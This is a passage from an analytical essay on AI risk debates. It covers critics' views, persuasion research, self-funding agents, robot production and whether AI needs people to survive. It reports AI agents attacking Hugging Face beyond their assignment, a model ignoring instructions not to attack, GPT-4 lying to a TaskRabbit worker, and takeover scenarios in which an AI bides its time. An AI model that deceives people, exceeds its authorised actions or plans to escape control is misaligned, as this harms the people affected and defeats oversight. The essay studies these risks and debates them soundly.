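Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI is too strange for normal policy. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

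Kapoor and Narayanan reply that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that governments can influence this. They recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software that hunts for security flaws automatically. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools mainly strengthened defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough, as when internet worms were new and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

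They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would need ever stronger powers over what companies release and researchers publish, and their efforts could still fail if a single breakthrough made training cheap. Resilience relies on many separate defences. For example, laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

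However, resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to spend money and work together, and the authors admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this. Resilience also helps only if a disaster leaves somebody able to recover, so people who think the first serious failure could kill everyone will find it inadequate, however well governments carry it out.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

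In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a response to the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had underplayed how uneven AI's progress is across fields, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

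These are substantial concessions. Their guide had said the core of their thesis was that risks appear when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The guide had also said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later the authors wrote that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They called themselves cautiously optimistic.

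They have kept most of their framework. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control rather than alignment. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. The urgent danger is cyberattacks, because agents can now carry them out by themselves. They also want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

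Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their expectation that trouble will arrive gradually. The public learned of the agents' misbehaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. This is a fair point against anyone who expected no warning. However, the incidents do not rule out MIRI's worry that a more capable system would wait until it was likely to succeed, because people would catch the clumsy systems first whether or not MIRI is right.

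### LeCun on dominance and safe design

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Some social animals evolved that drive because high rank helped them survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they would have no reason to seek dominance unless somebody built the motive into them.

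This objection works well against films in which a machine wants to rule, but it is weaker against instrumental convergence, in which a system resists interference because interference would stop it from finishing its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score and showed no sign of seeking status.

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) also proposes a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions. Another part of the system scores how bad each predicted result would be, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest total score. Engineers fix some of the scoring rules permanently, so that training cannot alter them.

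Suppose a household robot has to fetch coffee while a child plays in the hall. Each second adds a 1-point penalty, and engineers have permanently set the penalty for hitting a person at 1,000 points. The direct route takes 10 seconds and carries a 5% chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 points. A detour takes 25 seconds and carries no risk of a collision, so its penalty is 25 points and the robot takes it.

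The protection depends on accurate prediction. If the robot wrongly put the chance of a collision at 1%, the direct route would have a cost of only 20 and the robot would take it. Deception or the loss of a democracy would also be much harder to define and predict than a collision. The leading AI companies build language models instead, so even a perfect version of LeCun's design would not make their systems safe. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models.

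The events of mid-2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the rogue agent incidents "totally preventable" and the isolated environments meant to contain the agents "leaky and horribly designed". Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with him about the lack of precautions. LeCun also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that is hard to reconcile with the evidence that OpenAI's agents knew they were exceeding their assignment and that Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack.

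In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that building AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. In his view, current systems only reproduce human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. This exception is awkward for his argument because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software development.

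The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, is more worried than LeCun about the near future. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He was responding to the television interviews that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks and considers him a good witness to what people at the AI companies believe, though some of Coxon's other statements fall outside his expertise.

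### The critics who focus on present harms

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, argued that a language model strings words together based on how often they occur together, without understanding them. It also argued that larger models would do more harm to the environment and repeat the prejudices of the internet. Google fired Gebru over the paper in 2020, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). In March 2023 the four responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said the harm comes from what people and corporations do, and asked governments to make companies disclose what data they train on.

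Their argument is strongest when the harm has identifiable victims and someone could have prevented it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a fault that a company can measure and fix.

They also worry about the people who label data and filter violent or abusive text for AI companies, often for low pay. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), a radio programme about the book Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, points listeners to the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which these workers investigate their own workplaces. People who talk about AI as a creature that might rebel can easily forget the employers who decide how to treat these workers.

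Gebru made the same case after the incidents. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her complaint that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She says they are lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "a ploy for regulatory capture" in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). A month later, Duran interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) about whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

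Two left-wing magazines published opposing articles on the same day in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

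Gebru makes a strong argument about liability, and Kapoor and Narayanan want much the same thing. The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals less well than others. The proposal in Amodei's November essay, for example, would leave companies open to lawsuits. Calling AI unreliable is also accurate but incomplete, because AI agents can now carry out cyberattacks by themselves, even though chatbots still invent court cases. An unreliable system may be more dangerous if it is also powerful.

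### Jobs, fraud and false information

The clearest evidence of lost work concerns young people. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*). They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

Studies elsewhere found weaker effects. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).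 Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other factors, such as a weak economy, explain part of the decline.

Techtonic cites an earlier study of 25,000 workers, which found that AI saved its users about 3% of their time and that only 3% to 7% of that gain reached their pay. Someone earning $40,000 a year would get an extra $36 to $84 a year. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the figures show how little of an early gain may reach workers.

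These job losses belong on the lowest level of severity, but they could still count as "catastrophic" in the Delphi study, where the threshold for financial losses is $100 billion. If two million people lost jobs that paid $50,000 a year and took a year to find new ones, their lost wages alone would reach that threshold.

Measuring the money lost to fraud is easier than telling how much of the loss AI caused. In 2025, Americans reported losses from cyber-enabled crime that averaged about $60 per person, but the losses are very uneven, and some victims lose their life savings. The harm is serious and rising, but it too belongs on the lowest level.

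The evidence on false information is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their guide that many people had predicted AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, and that this had not happened by 2025. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore looks doubtful, though donors may not think that giving money was against their interests.

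Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election if it affected enough voters. The Delphi scale would count that as harm to democratic norms, which experts could rate as severe even if no one died.

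### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

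The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. When UCL asked AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, they gave similar answers.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening headlines push other concerns out of people's minds. But participants could call every problem very serious without having to choose between them, as legislators with limited time must. The experiments did not measure how lawmakers use their time, what newspapers choose to print or where research money goes. They also took place before the panic of September 2026, and reading a few headlines may affect people differently from weeks of saturation coverage.

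Legislatures can sometimes address both catastrophic risks and social harms. In autumn 2025 California adopted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots. The debate about catastrophe may still have drawn some attention away from other issues, but probably less than some critics suggest.

### Three arguments against existential risk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that such arguments appear often in the press but had received little careful academic attention. They reconstructed three of the most common so that readers could examine their premises.

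**The distraction argument** is that society should stop concentrating on existential risk because that focus takes attention from present harms. Even if it does, that isn't evidence about how large the risk is. A doctor's warning about a rare cancer might distract a patient from giving up smoking, but the patient could still have the cancer. The argument works only if the risk is small or nobody can do anything about it, and critics have to show that separately.

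**The argument from human frailty** is that the real danger comes from people, who misuse AI or trust it too much. This is often true of present harms, and it helps in deciding whom to blame and what to regulate. But a catastrophe is no less likely because people would cause it, since a nuclear war would also begin with human decisions. If anything, careless and competitive people make a powerful technology more dangerous to introduce.

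**The checkpoints argument** holds that people will have many opportunities to step in before AI becomes an existential threat. It is the strongest of the three arguments, and resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation of gradual trouble and LeCun's prediction of gradual progress. But at each checkpoint, somebody has to notice the problem, be willing to act and still be able to. UK AISI's staff met all three conditions in July, but only after three days. A government that feared losing a race might notice the problem in time and decide to carry on. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk.

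### Shared remedies and AI that does AI research

People who fear worse outcomes often reply that present and extreme harms share causes. A company that hurries a product to market may skip tests for both racial bias and deception. Some remedies overlap too. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru complains that AI researchers often document their work badly and test systems on their training data. Safety evaluators need the same faults corrected, because a model trained on the test data can look safer than it is.

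*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects six of their theses, starting with the claims that adoption will stay slow and that there are speed limits on progress. AI research may be the most important exception to slow adoption, because an AI company that uses its own model to improve the next one needs no outside customers and faces few regulators or committees that could slow it down.

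In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is somewhat suspicious of recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, the company would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress in that year without AI's help. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before it sold shares to the public.

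The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found such evidence persuasive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The futurist Ramez Naam remains doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that doubling the speed of research is a long way from an explosion, and that the speedup may not continue.

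Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that even self-improving AI would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the software. They also said in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to improving itself, but acknowledged that if it did, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong.

Slow adoption could also make some risks worse. AI companies and criminals can use a new model within days, while the hospitals and schools that resilience depends on may take years to buy better defences. If research also speeds up, each year of delay leaves them further behind.

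## Whether lacking a body limits what AI can do

Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, since it is only software. Some think real intelligence needs a body. Others think software can't do serious physical harm, or that an AI that got rid of people would soon lose the power stations and chip factories they run. By late 2026, little remained to support the claim about intelligence, but the claim that AI needs people to survive was still largely true.

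### Intelligence without a body

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that can sense and act. In a 1963 experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled another around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth, but the carried ones didn't avoid a steep drop until they had spent time moving around freely.

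The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to machines. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that AI researchers were wrong to start by teaching computers chess and logic. An elephant can do neither, but it copes with the world far better than any computer of the time could. Brooks built simple robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, and hoped to add more advanced abilities later.

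Yann LeCun makes a related argument about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as much information through her eyes as the largest language models get from text. Much of what she learns is too obvious for anyone to write down, such as what happens when she tilts a full cup. But an AI system could learn a good deal of this from video, so the argument supports the need for richer experience more than the need for a body.

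Systems trained mainly on language have since done things that the strong version of this view seemed to rule out. An unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that month, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. A defender of embodied cognition can reply that these models get their understanding from people with bodies, who wrote their training text. That may be true, but such a model can still find a flaw in a bank's software.

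The embodied view has much stronger support on physical skill. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment of robots for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that robots were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses, but that most handling and assembly was still confined to laboratories. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was to position one type of plank while a person drove in the screws. Another robot took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door, and had apparently trained on that particular lock.

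AI has partly developed in the reverse of the order Brooks recommended. Several leading robot companies now start with a model trained on language and images and adapt it to control a body. Figure has connected its humanoid robots to OpenAI's models to help them work out what needs doing. AI's physical clumsiness is therefore a real limit, but it is weak evidence of how well AI can plan.

### Ways for software to act on the world

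The second claim rests on the observations that people can switch software off and that software can't handle physical objects. Both are sometimes decisive. UK AISI's staff ended their July incident within an hour of noticing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, points out in *On the Loose*, a personal essay in Hyperdimensional, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found the right machines and unplugged them.

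An AI system is harder to switch off when it has copied itself elsewhere or when a hospital depends on it. Being unable to handle physical objects is a more serious obstacle, but software can often get around it by using existing equipment, money and people.

**Networked infrastructure** already turns commands into physical events. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers by remotely opening networked circuit breakers. Staff restored the supply within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. The attack also shows that manual control is a good defence while enough people know how to use the equipment.

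The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, after infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, LEAP's forecasters most often expected major harm events to come from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation came next. In most of these cases, somebody would already have given the AI control of a machine, so it would not need to acquire a body.

An AI could also use **machines that others have built** by hacking into them. Ball notes that agents will be able to operate any internet-connected equipment, and that nothing prevents people from connecting a bulldozer. However, a hijacker can only make a machine do what it was built to do. Most industrial robots follow a fixed script, so a hijacker who took over a car factory would control hundreds of arms that can only weld the same few joints. Drones and vehicles are more worrying because they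 can move around.

Money can buy many of the things an AI lacks. An agent with a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet can rent computers, order parts and pay people who never meet their employer. These purchases leave records, and many suppliers check who is buying, which gives investigators a way to trace the payments.

People are the most capable bodies available to an AI agent, and it could hire them. Companies already do this for machines. Brooks describes gig workers who use an app called Honk to find driverless Waymo cars and shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo pays them because the cars can't close their own doors. During OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in 2023, the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, to explain why it needed help with a test meant to keep out bots. The worker believed the lie, although researchers had assisted the model with parts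 of the exercise.

### Persuading people in a text chat

The best evidence on how well AI can influence strangers comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

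Hackenburg's team tried to give the human side every advantage. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results.

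The advantage came from speed. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Faster replies let the AI systems make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Tailoring messages to the individual may matter less, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies have found conflicting results.

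In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus. An AI system raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large, a slightly higher ratio than an earlier version of the study had found.

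Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Participants had also agreed to take part, had talked for a median of 14 minutes in the political experiments and had risked only £1. An AI outside an experiment would first have to get someone's attention, often past login checks and spam filters.

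These limits matter a lot for an AI seeking lasting influence over a society, but less for a single deception, because a technician tricked into resetting a password only has to believe the false story until the reset is done. An AI could also approach far more people than a human could. If only one person in 10,000 would agree to some request, a canvasser who asked 30 people a day would need about 11 months to find that person. Software that could hold 10,000 conversations at once might do it in an afternoon, though the other 9,999 people could report the request.

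The experiments tested only text. People may do better face to face, where rapport and status matter more, so lacking a body could put AI at a real disadvantage there.

### Harms that still need hands

Together, these routes are enough for an AI to commit fraud, blackmail and sabotage, and to cause long power cuts. These acts could plausibly produce a major harm event, and governments have already experienced most of them on a smaller scale.

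A biological attack requires someone to obtain materials, run equipment and notice when a culture has gone wrong. An AI could advise a willing accomplice, but an amateur may fail and a trained biologist may question the purpose of the work. Faster thinking also can't eliminate the time that laboratory work takes, since cells grow at the same rate however quickly an AI analyzes the results. Similarly, an AI might design a factory in an hour, but building it would still mean waiting for deliveries and for concrete to set.

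Lacking a body mainly limits an AI acting alone. It doesn't protect people from someone who uses AI to help them cause harm, which is why experts worry about misuse. Its effect on a superintelligence is harder to judge, because such a system might need fewer experiments or find accomplices more easily.

### Agents that pay their own way

An AI is much harder to switch off if no company owns the computers it runs on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and colleagues, describes software that earns money online, pays for its own computing and launches copies of itself. In the paper's example, an agent earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster, spends $0.75 on running costs and uses the rest to start another agent.

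Ball considers such agents inevitable. He expects their weights to be spread across many cloud computing companies, so shutting down one company's servers would not stop them. Some may escape from a laboratory, and people may release others deliberately. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of independent agents as performance art or to prove a point.

Ball identifies the high cost of running a large model as one natural limit. Ordinary software can copy itself almost for free, but every copy of an agent needs computing power and electricity. Ball expects competition to push down the price of online work until it barely covers these costs. By the paper's figures, an agent keeps $4.25 from each job, enough to cover the running costs of more than five others. If competition cut the price of a poster to $0.80, the agent would keep only 5 cents and would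 have to finish 15 jobs to pay for one more. Crime might pay better, so Ball expects many of these agents to commit it.

Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and manage companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an owner accountable, because it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Lacking a body gives an AI agent an advantage here, since the threat of prison helps keep human managers honest. But Harari's point about money doesn't fit the agents Ball describes. If an agent stops running when it can't pay its bills, freezing its account is a severe punishment, provided the authorities can find the account.

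Ball therefore wants agents to have permanent identifiers, so that banks and suppliers could shut out the ones that break the law. He would also make it hard for agents without a responsible human to buy property or operate heavy equipment. He opposes a complete ban because it would push even well-behaved agents into crime.

All of this was still a forecast when Ball wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement computers. Ball also calls it "deeply unclear" how many agents could support themselves, so "inevitable" seems too strong if he means more than a few. He says a serious loss of control is possible but does not think human extinction is likely. Even a successful swarm would depend on people to replace broken parts in the buildings where it rented space and to run the electricity companies it paid.

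### What a machine economy would need

An AI that killed nearly everyone would also kill the people who maintain the machines it runs on. Large parts of the electricity grid would probably fail within days, because nobody would deliver fuel, balance supply with demand or repair faults. Backup generators at data centres usually hold only a few days of fuel. Some solar farms and dams could keep working for much longer, and an AI might prepare a site with its own power beforehand.

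Computer chips would be a slower problem. If 5% of an AI's chips failed each year and nothing replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years and about 8% after fifty. Eventually the AI would need to make new chips. Chip factories depend on extremely pure chemicals and on printing machines with around 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers need metals from mines, which in turn need vehicles, spare parts and power.

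A self-sustaining machine economy would have to do all this work, including building the robots that do it. It wouldn't need farms, schools or hospitals, so it could be far smaller than the human economy. It also wouldn't have to be complete at the start, as long as it expanded faster than its equipment wore out. But a single missing skill could stop it, and nobody has run any of these industries from mine to finished product without people.

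Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could bypass most of the industrial economy by designing tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Living things show that self-copying machinery is possible, but not that an AI could design a useful new kind quickly or without years of laboratory work by people.

### Robots in 2026

Robots are common, but most are specialised. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Its companion summary, *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), adds that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 24% more than the year before.

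Humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, are much rarer. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. For 2025, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) gives the federation's count of sales, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates production for Epoch AI. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count by the research firm IDC, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports three others, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives the highest count.

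| Who counted | Period | Humanoid robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | About 16,000 produced |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 shipped |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | More than 22,000 shipped |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 shipped |
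| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | First half of 2026 | More than 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies |
| Chinese national industry group | First half of 2026 | More than 40,000 shipped from China |

The highest count of humanoid robot shipments for early 2026 is more than twice the lowest, partly because "shipped" can mean several things. Liao reports that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. But all the counts show that numbers are rising fast.

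The number of humanoid robots shipped is a poor measure of how much useful work they do. Denain and Rivière found in April 2026 that most humanoids could do little useful work and that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Some have since moved to trial production lines, where they sort and carry parts. In a one-hour demonstration, a Figure humanoid handled packages on a conveyor belt with about 95% accuracy, according to the company, but at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. Simpler machines do better. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, unloads heavy boxes in real warehouses, apparently faster than people do.

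The main obstacle for robots is adapting to new objects and places. Language models could learn from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says progress will depend partly on high-quality training data. Touch is another weakness. Fortune (2025) quotes Cosima du Pasquier, whose company works on giving robots a sense of touch, as saying that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb".

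Experts disagree about how quickly this will change. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that hardware takes decades to spread. He first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and nearly forty years later Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars. In a separate forecast, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has long experience with the problem, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

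Other forecasters are more optimistic. On Metaculus, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Brooks could also be right, because a cheap robot that learns from video might still be clumsy.

LEAP's scenario of rapid progress requires great physical skill as well as intellectual ability. On average, the experts predicted that only 23% of the panel would choose it in 2030. This suggests that most of them doubted robots would be that capable by then, though some might have doubted the intellectual abilities instead.

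### How quickly robots could replace workers

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main shortage would be of reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the 2026 supply would have limited production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

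Their figures allow a very rough estimate of when a machine economy could do without people. Suppose it needed the equivalent of 50 million workers. A robot that works a third as fast as a person but for 20 hours a day does about 6.7 hours of human work, or 83% of an eight-hour shift, so the economy would need 60 million robots. Building them would take 3,750 years at the 2025 rate of 16,000 a year, 20 years at 3 million a year, and six years at 10 million a year.

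Robots also wear out, which makes the slower production rates even less adequate. If a robot lasts ten years, a world that makes 3 million a year can never have more than 30 million working at once, which is half the number needed. The result depends heavily on the guess of 50 million workers, and some tasks might suit simpler machines than humanoids. Even so, robots would need to become far more capable and numerous before an AI could safely do without people.

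Robots could shorten the wait by helping to build more robots, and a superintelligence could shorten it by managing the expansion better than people do. Denain and Rivière mostly set both possibilities aside and assume that human engineers are in charge. Their estimates therefore fit the next few years better than a world in which superintelligence already exists.

### Whether the dependence protects people

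An AI that plans ahead and wants to keep running has a strong reason not to kill the people who supply its electricity. Instrumental convergence might lead it to resist being switched off, and the same logic would lead it to protect power station staff. For now, this is one of the better arguments against expecting a sudden attack by a capable AI acting on its own.

Lacking a body is still a reason to expect delay. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can run the economy before it kills people. A system with that plan would have good reason to be helpful in the meantime, especially by helping companies build robots, which would look like ordinary business. Even so, the delay is valuable because it gives researchers more time to learn a system's goals and governments more time to notice if something is wrong.

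AI's dependence on infrastructure run by people gives no protection against a system that doesn't plan for its own survival. An agent trying to maximise a test score may not account for the effect on its power supply. Some of the Hugging Face agents jeopardised even their own tasks. A more powerful system with equally narrow goals could cause a disaster that also destroyed the computers it ran on. A group that wants to end civilisation could also misuse AI, and it won't worry about who will run the chip factories.

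An AI that needs human workers does not need them to be free. It could pay people, threaten them or manage them, as companies already do with software that assigns shifts and deliveries. People would still have some bargaining power, because they could strike. Capable robots would remove that bargaining power by ending the AI's need for human maintenance.

### The rungs a missing body affects most

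Lacking a body makes almost no difference to how much AI can disrupt society, since fraud, false information and the automation of office work need only software. It is a small obstacle to a major harm event, because an attack on infrastructure or an error in a control system could cause one.

How much lacking a body would limit an AI in causing a global catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI that started a nuclear war with a false warning would rely on existing weapons and the crews trained to launch them. An engineered pandemic would require skilled laboratory work, so an AI would have to find human help or wait for much better robots.

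Lacking a body does less to prevent permanent disempowerment than to prevent other severe outcomes. People could be paid to keep driving trucks and repairing power lines while software made more and more of the decisions.

Lacking a body matters most for whether an AI could cause human extinction. Killing everyone would probably require physical means, and to outlast humanity, an AI would first need machines that could replace human workers. Whether an AI that was not trying to survive could kill everyone depends on how many people would survive the first disaster and whether they could recover.

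## Whether a catastrophe would become extinction

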